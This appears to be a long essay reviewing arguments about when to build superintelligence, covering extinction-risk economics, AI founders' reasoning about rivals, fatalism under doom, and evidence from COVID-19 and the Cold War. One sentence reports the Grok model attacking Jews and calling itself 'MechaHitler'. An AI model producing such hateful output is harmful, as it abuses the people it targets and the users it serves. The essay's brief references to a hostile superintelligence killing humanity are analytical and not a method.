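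The risks from other new technologies weaken the case for waiting. By Ord's estimates, engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers, some still unforeseen, add up to about an 8% risk this century, close to his 10% for AI. Superintelligence might help humanity survive these dangers, and a long delay could mean facing them without it. McAleese concludes that a delay of centuries would be unwise, though an extra year might reduce the total risk. He would rather slow all the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, but admits this would be hard to coordinate.

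Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make a more general argument for speed. Suppose a stage of technology carries a 0.2% risk of extinction per year and humanity takes 100 years to grow out of it, for a total risk of about 18%. If growth is twice as fast, humanity gets through in 50 years and the total falls to under 10%, even if the danger in any given decade is higher because the worst years come sooner. Risk may also rise at first and then decline, because as people grow richer they value their lives more compared with further consumption and spend more on safety. Aschenbrenner argues that faster growth brings this decline forward, in an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020). On this account, permanent stagnation isn't safe, because any constant risk, however small, eventually destroys a civilisation that never moves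 past it.

The argument works for state risk, but if each new technology carries a fixed transition risk, arriving at it sooner leaves the total transition risk unchanged. If haste makes each step more dangerous, faster growth can raise the overall risk. Suppose that at today's pace humanity faces another 2% of state risk and 8% of transition risk, and that doubling the pace halves the state risk but doubles the transition risk. The total is roughly 10% at today's pace, 17% at double the pace and 8% at half. Half speed is the safest, and going much slower raises the total again. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reproduces, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the safest growth rate may then be finite, but write that it stays positive "as long as there is any state risk at all".

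The argument has other limits that matter for AI. In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe an acceleration that is neutral between sectors, so protective technologies speed up along with dangerous ones, unlike in a rush to build more capable AI while safety research lags behind. They also allow that acceleration can increase risk when policy fails badly enough. Their result concerns whether humanity ever suffers a catastrophe, but people alive now care about when it happens, and faster growth could bring the most dangerous years into their lifetimes.

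### How much risk extra wealth is worth

Superintelligence might also make people very rich. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk that would justify. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% for each year it runs and carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times their yearly consumption of $40,000. The expected loss of life from running AI for another year is therefore worth 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so it is worth running. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12%, and the best choice is to stop at once.

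As people get richer, they value life more relative to further consumption, and AI should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and society should run AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing can rise by at most a sixth from its present level, and society should run AI for four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

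Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a single gamble at the start. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth doesn't justify a large risk of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds that people would tolerate little risk when γ is above 1, however fast AI makes the economy grow. Longer lives can justify more risk because their value isn't capped in the same way. A person who expects to live 200 years instead of 100 can rationally accept a much greater chance of dying now. The case for risking extinction therefore depends mainly on the medical advances AI might bring.

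Jones finds, surprisingly, that giving more weight to the future can make a planner accept more risk from AI. It usually makes a planner more careful, and with γ at 2 and unlimited wealth it cuts the acceptable risk from about 7% to 3%. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations live longer too. This planner can only adopt AI now or never adopt it, and Jones notes that it may be better to wait until further research can no longer reduce the risk. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) allows for safety progress during a pause, and results from corrected code dated August 2025 show that some pause is best in certain cases.

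### Consent, future generations and irreversibility

A heart patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life and agrees to the risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and he argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. In the online discussion, Bostrom answered a similar objection by saying that one can study how a choice would affect people's interests without settling who should make it. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't justify a company acting on the results, because the best launch date for an 80-year-old may be a terrible one for a 20-year-old, and neither has asked the company to choose.

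People also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Jan Kulveit pointed out in the same discussion that they want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children, which favours waiting, roughly offsets concern for elderly parents, which favours speed. His reply covers only relatives who are already alive, and he left the wish for humanity to continue to a separate analysis of existential risk, which he may never write.

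Even a weak concern for future generations makes a large difference. Another reader reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years, and those who waited could still expect about 1,000 more years of life. Both Bostrom's and Jones's models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people disagree. If a tenth of the population dies, the rest of humanity survives and can have descendants.

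Bostrom told his critics that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is the whole of ethics, and that he was working out what one part of a more complex view implies. His critics still had some reason to complain, because the paper presents the surgery comparison as the right way to think about superintelligence without saying that it holds only if future people don't count.

Delay also keeps options open, because developers can end a pause early if safety research goes well, but nobody can reverse an extinction. Jones cites a result by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that adopting a transformative technology later can be best when some of its harms are irreversible. But the delay is also irreversible for anyone who dies during the pause. The argument from irreversibility weakens as researchers learn less from each further year of waiting, during which another 62 million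 people die.

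## Founders who built AI because they thought someone else would

Bostrom's models assume that somebody can choose when superintelligence arrives. The founders of OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic feared the technology but doubted that anyone could hold it back, and they started companies to build it themselves.

### What the founders wrote and said

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would get "startup-like compensation" if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth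 a conversation. The exchange became public through Musk's 2024 lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it in full.

A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. The lab would build the first general AI and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". When it was unclear how to use the technology for the good of the world, five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide. Altman also proposed releasing a letter about regulating AI, but only after the lab was under way. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

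Musk later gave a more personal reason. He testified in 2026 that Larry Page, Google's co-founder and his rival, had told him it would be fine if AI wiped out all humans as long as the AI survived, and had called him a "speciesist" for objecting. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports that he told the court OpenAI exists because of that remark.

Musk left OpenAI in 2018, after its other founders refused to let him take control. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause work on their most powerful systems for at least six months, and in July he launched xAI. Hagy (2023), in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*, quotes him as saying that AGI seemed certain to happen, so one could "either be a spectator or a participant", and spectators have little influence. Also in July, Business Insider reported, he said that he would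 "press pause" on AI if he could, but that it didn't seem realistic. He also thought competition keeps companies honest, according to the summary of the launch talk in *Elon Musk Announces xAI*.

Two years later, at the launch of the company's Grok 4 model, Musk predicted that AI would most likely be good for humanity. He added that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, saying, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." In 2023 he had wanted to take part to influence the outcome, but this remark would make sense even from someone with no influence. It was an aside and may not mean much. But in the same week Grok attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler", and Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, judged that Musk had put speed ahead of safety in his hurry to overtake Altman.

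Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gives a more technical reason. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the familiar argument that safety researchers need powerful systems to study, and points out that some safety methods work only on large models. It adds that the company might prefer the transition to powerful AI to take centuries, but has to prepare for what it expects. Askell and Carlsmith make the argument about rivals more plainly in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. They call the company's strategy "a calculated bet" and reason that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. They also concede that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure.

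### The replaceability argument

All three companies rely on some version of the same argument, which rests on the idea that a developer who stays out will simply be replaced by another:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. How well it goes depends on who builds it.
3. We would build it more safely than the others.
4. Our joining will not make the others faster or more careless by enough to cancel this advantage.
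5. Therefore we should build it.

The first premise is ambiguous. Altman asked whether anyone could *stop* humanity from developing AI, meaning a permanent halt. Even if nobody could, AI might arrive ten years sooner or later depending on who works on it. The founders' statements mostly leave out the fourth premise, although a new company brings money, talent and publicity to the race and gives the others a reason to hurry.

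Suppose two careless companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and either would cause an existential catastrophe with a probability of 30%. A careful company, whose own risk would be only 15%, joins them and has a one-in-three chance of building it first. If nothing else changes, the overall risk falls to 25%. But if the newcomer also brings superintelligence two years closer, and each lost year of safety research adds three percentage points to every company's risk, then the careful company's risk is 21%, its rivals' is 36%, and the overall risk is 31%. The founders could truthfully say that their company is much safer than its competitors, even though starting it raised the overall risk from 30% to 31%.

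In general, joining helps if the newcomer's chance of winning, multiplied by its safety advantage, exceeds the number of years lost, multiplied by the risk that each lost year adds. In the example, the first product is five points and two years are lost, so joining helps if each lost year adds less than 2.5 points of risk. The table extends the example to several careful companies that join one after another. Each brings superintelligence two years closer, and all companies in the race are equally likely to win.

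| Careful companies that join | Lost years add no risk | 1 point per lost year | 3 points per lost year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| One | 25% | 27% | 31% |
| Two | 22.5% | 26.5% | 34.5% |
| Three | 21% | 27% | 39% |

If each lost year adds one point of risk, as McAleese guessed, the first careful company lowers the overall risk a good deal, the second lowers it very little, and the third raises it. Later founders add less safety for the same loss of time because they partly take the place of earlier careful ones. A company might also make its rivals more careful by its example, as Anthropic hopes to do. If there is one newcomer and each lost year adds three points, the newcomer would have to cut each rival's risk by more than 1.5 points to make up for the harm.

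Nobody has measured these quantities for the real companies, but there are signs that the fourth premise is weak. Readers of *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation of the court documents posted on the forum LessWrong, argue that OpenAI intensified a race in which Google's DeepMind had no real competitor. OpenAI later released ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment, and by 2023 Musk had founded xAI to compete with OpenAI. Google might have moved just as fast without OpenAI, though the history gives little reason to assume so.

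Anthropic acknowledged that safety-minded research could speed up dangerous technology, and it generally didn't publish its capability research. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research, releasing it only when the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. That restraint may have delayed the race somewhat, but a company that waits for others to catch up can slow frontier development only while it leads.

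Investors can reason the same way as founders. In a LessWrong discussion, *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, one early backer of Anthropic says the company would have raised as much money without its first investors, perhaps on better terms. If so, his money did little to speed up AI or to make it safer. An investor who disclaims a company's harms because he was replaceable can't take credit for its benefits either.

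### Slowing down as the option nobody tried

In his email, Altman gives no reasons for thinking that AI was unstoppable. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) describes the same confidence among people who worked on AI safety. She had colleagues who had spent over a decade trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, yet dismissed the idea of persuading people not to build a dangerous one as unrealistic. Grace had no firm view on whether a slowdown would work, but she objected that people took on enormous technical problems enthusiastically and showed little interest in solving political ones.

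They gave Grace many reasons not to slow AI down. A slowdown would hold back the most careful companies and countries and leave AI development to reckless ones. Coordinating the whole world seemed hopeless, and campaigning against AI companies would alienate friends who worked there. Some thought that any delay would only postpone their deaths by a few years. Grace suspected that they habitually treated every force as either zero or overwhelming, and so counted a delay that can't last forever as no delay at all. Altman's step from "nobody can stop it" to "we should do it first" fits her description.

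Grace argues against the belief that technology follows a fixed path by listing valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have mostly avoided human cloning and the genetic modification of babies without an explicit agreement, although a country that pursued them might gain an advantage. Coordination can also take ordinary forms, such as funders moving money to safer research, journals delaying publication, and scientists coming to see some work as shameful.

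Her examples refute the claim that economic pressure always overrides restraint, but they don't show that AI would be easy to restrain. Cloning doesn't bring in billions of dollars within a few years, and drug regulators already had the legal power to say no. The vaccine ban is also an uncomfortable precedent, because that caution probably led to many deaths.

Three months after Grace's essay, the open letter that Musk signed called for a pause, and prominent people again said a pause was unworkable. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to warn about AI, said that if the research didn't happen in the United States, it would happen in China. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it a collective action problem, and Aidan Gomez of the AI company Cohere said a pause was "not plausibly implementable", as Fortune (2023) reported. Musk himself said he hadn't thought anyone would agree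 to it. The developers did not pause. In September 2026, however, eleven years after Altman's email, Altman and Musk publicly backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier AI development, according to Murphy (2026).

Earlier that year, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling", presumably because people who hold it stop trying to prevent the disaster. A few lines before, he described humanity's encounter with powerful AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". The two statements are consistent, but the belief that AI is coming regardless can also help to make itself true. Each founder who acts on it adds a competitor, which gives the next founder more reason to think that nobody will stop.

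### Fear, money and ambition

Many people don't believe the founders were afraid. They suspect the companies warn of danger to advertise how powerful their products are, distract the public from present harms, or win rules that would shut out smaller competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in AI. The dates count strongly against the idea that they invented the danger to sell products, but the founders could have been afraid and still started their companies for other reasons.

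The AI researcher David Krueger also rejected the publicity-stunt theory in testimony to Canada's parliament, published on openparliament.ca. He described chief executives as desperate because they are a few years from building something that scares them, and said they would like someone to defuse the race. He thinks they are wrong to believe this is impossible, because governments could restrict the computer chips and energy that the race requires. Other motives he named were the belief that "somebody else will" do it, the wish to make a great deal of money, and, for some people, the hope that AI will replace humanity as the next step in evolution.

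In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, say they think the belief in an unstoppable rival explains only part of the founders' behaviour. They put more weight on optimism, status and a culture that has grown used to extreme risk. Engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will fail seriously in fifty years. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%, at least 10,000 times as high. This comparison doesn't quite answer the argument that someone else would build AI anyway, because a bridge engineer has no reason to think that a worse bridge would be built if he refused the job.

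Yudkowsky and Soares's point about selection is harder to answer. People who heard the arguments about extinction and expected alignment to be very difficult didn't found AI companies, so the founders were the ones who thought they could manage it. The third premise of the replaceability argument, that *we* would be safer, therefore comes from unusually confident people. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the founders ever felt that the danger might kill their own friends and children. They knew many of the founders, but they admit that this is a guess.

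The emails contain evidence of several motives, some self-interested and some not. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, told Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions. They feared that Musk's terms would let him use AGI to become a dictator, and they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also offered to give up their shares and personal control if that would keep the group together.

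The jury in the 2026 trial found that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's founding mission (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk presented himself as the defender of the company's safety mission, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and pass control of it to his children (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Musk also acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). Both sides agreed that building AI takes enormous amounts of money (O'Brien, *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, 2026), so even a founder with no interest in wealth would have had to attract investors seeking a profit.

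Private emails are better evidence of motive than public statements, but these emails were part of a negotiation, and each side later used them in a lawsuit. Anthropic's accounts are public and date from after its founding. Together, the documents show that several founders feared AI and thought it couldn't be stopped before they had a company to protect, but not what those founders would have done if AI had offered neither money nor fame.

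Their behaviour in a slowdown would be a better test, but the evidence so far is inconclusive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus for its public share sale to mean that the company will not slow down on its own. He adds that its business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A founder who sincerely believes the replaceability argument would refuse to slow down alone, but so would one who mainly wants to win. Their choices should differ only when an agreement also binds their rivals.

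## Does expecting extinction make people less careful?

Expecting extinction might make even a developer without rivals careless. People make sacrifices for a future they think someone will enjoy, and the less likely that future seems, the less reason they have to do so. Growiec and Prettner (2025) build an economic model of this idea in *The Paradox of Doom* and conclude that people who recognise a higher risk of extinction become more impatient, which leaves them less willing to pay to prevent it.

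### Why children are no hedge against extinction

The model leaves out every reason for discounting later benefits except the chance that nobody will be there to enjoy them. Each year humanity dies out with probability *M*. If it survives, each person dies with probability *m*, whatever their age. Someone who cares only about themselves is still alive after *t* years with probability

[(1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)]^*t*

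and should multiply the value of any benefit in year *t* by that figure. For small risks this amounts to a discount rate of *M* + *m*. A selfish person doesn't care whether they die alone or with everyone else, so the two risks count equally. Musk's remark that he would like to be alive to see advanced AI, even if it went badly, fits this kind of impatience.

Suppose the same person cares about their descendants as much as about themselves. With a birth rate of *b*, the family grows by a factor of (1 + *b*)(1 − *m*) each year until humanity dies out, and the discount rate becomes roughly *M* + *m* − *b*. In a family of constant size, births exactly replace deaths, so *m* and *b* cancel, leaving only *M*. Growiec and Prettner summarize this as "we had better not all die on the same day". An old woman can sensibly plant an orchard because her grandchildren will eat the fruit, but having more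 grandchildren doesn't help if everyone dies in the same year.

If the risks of personal death and human extinction are each 1% a year, a benefit 50 years away keeps about 37% of its value for the selfish person and 61% for the parent. Without the risk of extinction, it would keep 61% for the selfish person and 100% for the parent. News that the world may end gives parents a reason to stop saving for their children, which a diagnosis of terminal illness does not. Growiec and Prettner also take the viewpoint of a gene, for which children are only a partial hedge against a parent's death because each child carries half of the parent's genes.

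These results depend on the risk people perceive, whether or not they are right. Growiec and Prettner think governments now behave as if *M* were close to zero. Convincing them of the danger could make them more impatient, leading them to invest less in safety and so increase the danger. In the model, the probability of extinction is the same every year. If people instead knew the exact date, they would have no extra reason before then to prefer this year's benefits to next year's, but they would have no reason to start anything whose benefits would come only after it.

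### What a point of safety is worth

Growiec and Prettner derive discount rates but don't model the decision to reduce *M*. To estimate the value of reducing it, suppose each future year is worth 1, other discounting totals 1% a year, and the hazard rate stays at *M*. The whole future is then worth 1/(0.01 + *M*). The table shows the gain from permanently lowering the yearly risk by one percentage point.

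| Yearly risk of extinction | Value before | Value after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 9% | 9.1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 5% to 4% | 16.7 | 20 | 3.3 |
| 2% to 1% | 33.3 | 50 | 16.7 |
| 1% to zero | 50 | 100 | 50 |

If the yearly risk of extinction is 10%, removing the last percentage point of risk is worth 55 times as much as removing the first. At 10%, humanity lasts about ten more years on average, and removing one point adds only about one year because the other nine points remain.

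This supports the paradox, but it is a poor reason to neglect safety. A gain of 0.9 is nine-tenths of everything that humanity would enjoy in a year, and nobody spends anything close to that on preventing extinction. The gains also add up, so that removing the whole 10% is worth 91, while someone who starts from 1% can gain only 50. A small reduction is therefore worth less when risk is high, but eliminating the risk is worth more. An engineer who sees only the small reduction may give up, although the same figures give a government good reason to try to eliminate the risk entirely.

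Growiec and Prettner allow one exception to their paradox. If people believe that a measure, such as a pause in dangerous AI research, will succeed, they can support it and lower their estimate of *M* at the same time. This exception is very large, since few people would support a safety measure they expected to fail.

The paradox disappears if the danger is a single transition, such as the arrival of superintelligence. Suppose that humanity dies with probability *p* at that point and otherwise has a future worth 100. The expected value is 100(1 − *p*), so removing one percentage point of risk adds 1, whether the risk falls from 90% to 89% or from 1% to zero. Bostrom's timing model treats the launch of superintelligence as this kind of transition, and a higher starting risk generally favours a longer wait in that model.

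Part of the paradox returns if humanity must survive several transitions in a row. With five independent steps that each carry a 10% risk, cutting the first step's risk by one percentage point raises the chance of surviving all five by 0.66 points, because humanity still has to survive the other four. If each step carries a 50% risk, the gain is only 0.06 points. Thinking the next system is very dangerous therefore doesn't give a developer less reason to make it safer, but expecting every later system to be just as dangerous does. Which case applies depends on whether the arrival of superintelligence would decide humanity's survival once or be followed by one dangerous release after another.

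### Thorstad's challenge to pessimists

David Thorstad raises the same problem for existential risk in general. Many people who want to reduce that risk believe both that it is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argued that the first belief undermines the second. A later version, *High risk, low reward*, was newly published when his university, Vanderbilt, described it in September 2023 (*Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it*, 2023).

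Thorstad starts from a simple model by Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r*. The future is worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is four centuries of life at a risk of 20% and almost a thousand at 0.1%. Someone who reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises humanity's chance of surviving it by *fr*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, so the gain is

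*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%, because the starting risk cancels out of the calculation. If safety work instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, a higher estimate of the risk makes that work less valuable. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth half a century of life when the risk is 0.2%, but only 1/200 of a century when it is 20%.

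Aiming to reduce the risk in all future centuries doesn't strengthen the pessimist's case much. If the risk starts at 20% per century, a programme that cut it by nine-tenths in each of them would be worth 45 centuries. That is enormous by ordinary standards but tiny compared with the billions of years in Bostrom's argument.

Pessimists can avoid this conclusion by assuming that humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end if people survive it. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries of human life, for reducing this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

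| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad explains the pattern by imagining a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left. This kind of fatalism is rational only when the danger persists for a long time.

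Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short. Pessimists think that new technology has made the world dangerous, and later technology will be more powerful. He finds Ord's hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague to support the very large fall in risk that the argument requires. He finds Aschenbrenner's claim that richer societies will buy more safety more promising, but objects that it treats consumption as the source of danger, when most pessimists worry about technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it.

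In one reply, *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) agrees that humanity's long-run prospects are poor unless something fundamental changes. Settling space might be such a change, because independent settlements would be less likely to die out all at once. But it would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence that could travel between them.

Thorstad's argument affects AI pessimists less than others because he sets aside the possibility that matters most to them. A superintelligence that went well might end the dangerous period, for example by giving one authority the power to manage every other risk. Thorstad mentions this in a footnote but considers it too complicated to settle in his paper. Like Bostrom, pessimists who give AI safety astronomical value still have to expect the world to be extremely safe afterwards. If they don't, they need a different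 reason for caution, such as the lives of people already alive.

### The doomed climber

Impatience would make people neglect safety work, but Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety work can itself be harmful. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a fall that would break a few bones into one that kills her.

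The argument for AI has the same form:

1. An AI system will certainly fail at some point. They suggest counting as a failure any event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things are likely to be.
3. Safety work delays the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.
5. Therefore they shouldn't do the safety work.

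Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion is hard to believe. They defend the first premise by pointing out that every safeguard depends on fallible people and machines. Each step toward near-perfect safety is also harder than the last, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if AI improved safety as much as it increased the danger, the balance would fluctuate, and a brief lapse in safety with a very powerful system could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

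The conclusion depends heavily on what happens after the first failure. Suppose an early failure does 1 unit of damage and a late one does 100. If the early failure would end AI development for good and the late one is otherwise certain, preventing the early failure adds 99 units of damage. But people might carry on after an early disaster and suffer the late one as well, with probability *q*. The safety work that prevents the early failure might also prevent the late one, with probability *s*. The work then reduces expected damage if 100(1 − *s*) is less than 1 + 100*q*, which means *s* must be greater than 0.99 − *q*. It must prevent the late failure more than 99% of the time if *q* is zero, but only more than 9% of the time if *q* is 90%.

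A disaster would therefore have to shock people into stopping, and industrial history gives little support for that. The gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 killed thousands of people, and the chemical industry kept growing. To the hope that people will learn from failures, Cappelen and colleagues reply that if their reasoning holds for one climb, it holds for every climb. But an early failure that neither teaches people anything nor stops them only adds to the damage. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their argument becomes much less clear if a final catastrophe is coming whatever people do, since safety work could still spare lives on the way. They suggest that safety work might also attract investment in that case and bring the catastrophe forward.

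Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the second premise stops applying once a failure would be fatal. If any failure above a certain level of power would kill everyone, a failure ten years later is better because people have ten more years to live. The first premise can be true without extinction being certain, and they also say that a superintelligence might ignore humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues' argument works best against safety research that makes a model easier to sell and so persuades a developer to build the next one sooner. Pacing and pauses have a different effect because they keep AI at less dangerous levels of capability for longer. The policies that Cappelen and colleagues say might follow from their argument include bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware, so accepting the whole argument gives no reason to build AI faster.

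### Evidence from the pandemic and the Cold War

People don't necessarily follow these models, but a randomised experiment early in the COVID-19 pandemic found a similar effect. From 26 to 29 March 2020, Akesson (2020), in *Beliefs and behaviors about COVID-19*, showed about 3,600 people online in the United States and Britain either a high or a low expert estimate of how many others each infected person would infect. Random assignment made it possible to test whether participants' beliefs changed their willingness to keep their distance from others. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* reports in its review of earlier work that those who thought the virus more infectious were *less* willing to take precautions.

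Taking fewer precautions when contacts are riskier can make sense for someone thinking only of their own infection. If each contact carries a 10% chance of infection, reducing ten contacts to five lowers the total chance from 65% to 41%. If each carries a 50% chance, the same reduction lowers it only from 99.9% to 97%. Precautions seem pointless when infection looks almost certain, even though they may still protect other people.

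The way a danger is described can also affect how fatalistic people are. In *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Hayes and Clerk (2021) showed some American participants a message saying that the virus was unstoppable and that efforts against it might do more harm than good. This message made participants more fatalistic, while an optimistic message about what people could achieve together made them less so. Participants who were more fatalistic after reading a message were less inclined to support measures against the virus. Fear was less consistently linked to fatalism. According to *Negative Affect, Fatalism, and Perceived Institutional Betrayal*, more fearful people were more fatalistic in Switzerland, but not in Israel.

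The fear of nuclear war is closer to the fear of extinction, and economists have looked for its effect on saving. All of the tests in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1982) linked a greater threat to substantially lower private saving in the United States, though Slemrod didn't consider them conclusive. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1990) found the same pattern across 19 rich countries in 1981–84. When the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10% higher, the net private saving rate was an estimated 4.1 percentage points lower.

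That effect is implausibly large. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more fell from 52% in 1983 to 29% in 1989. If the 10% in Slemrod's estimate means percentage points, American saving should have risen by about nine points, but it fell during the 1980s. Other causes may have hidden the effect. But the estimate is based on only 19 countries, so some unmeasured difference between them could easily have produced it.

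Data on individuals avoid some of these problems. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used two telephone surveys from 1990 and found that Americans who feared nuclear war more were less likely to be saving money. The link remained after accounting for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. However, because fear of war was not randomly assigned, the surveys are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the COVID-19 experiment.

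These findings apply only partly to AI developers. A frontier developer directly controls some of the danger, whereas a household can't prevent a nuclear war by saving, and one person's distancing does little to stop a pandemic. The nuclear studies also measured how people prepared for the future, and someone who saves less because the world may end could still vote for arms control. Those studies are therefore better evidence about whether an engineer contributes to a pension than about whether the engineer skips a safety test.

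Many developers also think the risk of extinction is low enough that it shouldn't make them much more impatient. Someone who expects a 20% chance of extinction from AI, spread evenly over the next 20 years, should add about 1.1 percentage points to their yearly discount rate, or about 4.4 points if the same risk is spread over five years. Growiec and Prettner cite an analysis of many experiments in which people discounted the future by an average of 33% a year. Ordinary impatience is therefore probably a bigger obstacle to long safety projects than fear of extinction. The COVID-19 evidence is more worrying in the case of engineers who think someone else will build dangerous AI anyway, because that belief, like the belief that infection is certain, makes one person's care seem useless.

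### Near-certain doom without recklessness

Eliezer Yudkowsky shows that someone can expect extinction and still reject recklessness. On April Fools' Day 2022, he published an essay, known as "Death with Dignity", in which he wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and would almost certainly die. Despite the date, the pessimism was serious. He proposed that people judge their work by how much it improved humanity's odds, rather than by whether it would save the world.

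He measured this improvement by the logarithm of the odds of survival, where the odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. Every doubling of the odds counts equally, so going from a 1 in 1,000 chance of survival to 2 in 1,000 counts about as much as going from 50% to 67%, although the first adds a tenth of a percentage point and the second adds 17. This gives pessimists a way to value small gains that otherwise look negligible, though they don't strictly need it, because even a tenth of a point would save millions of lives on average.

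Yudkowsky also warned that despair can tempt people to assume an unlikely plan will work because everyone is dead otherwise, or to lie and break other moral rules because the stakes are so high. He thought desperate schemes usually do harm and take resources from better work. He argued that if survival is still possible, it depends on people who still see the danger clearly and whom others can trust. A developer who races because "we're all doomed otherwise" is making the kind of bet he warned against.

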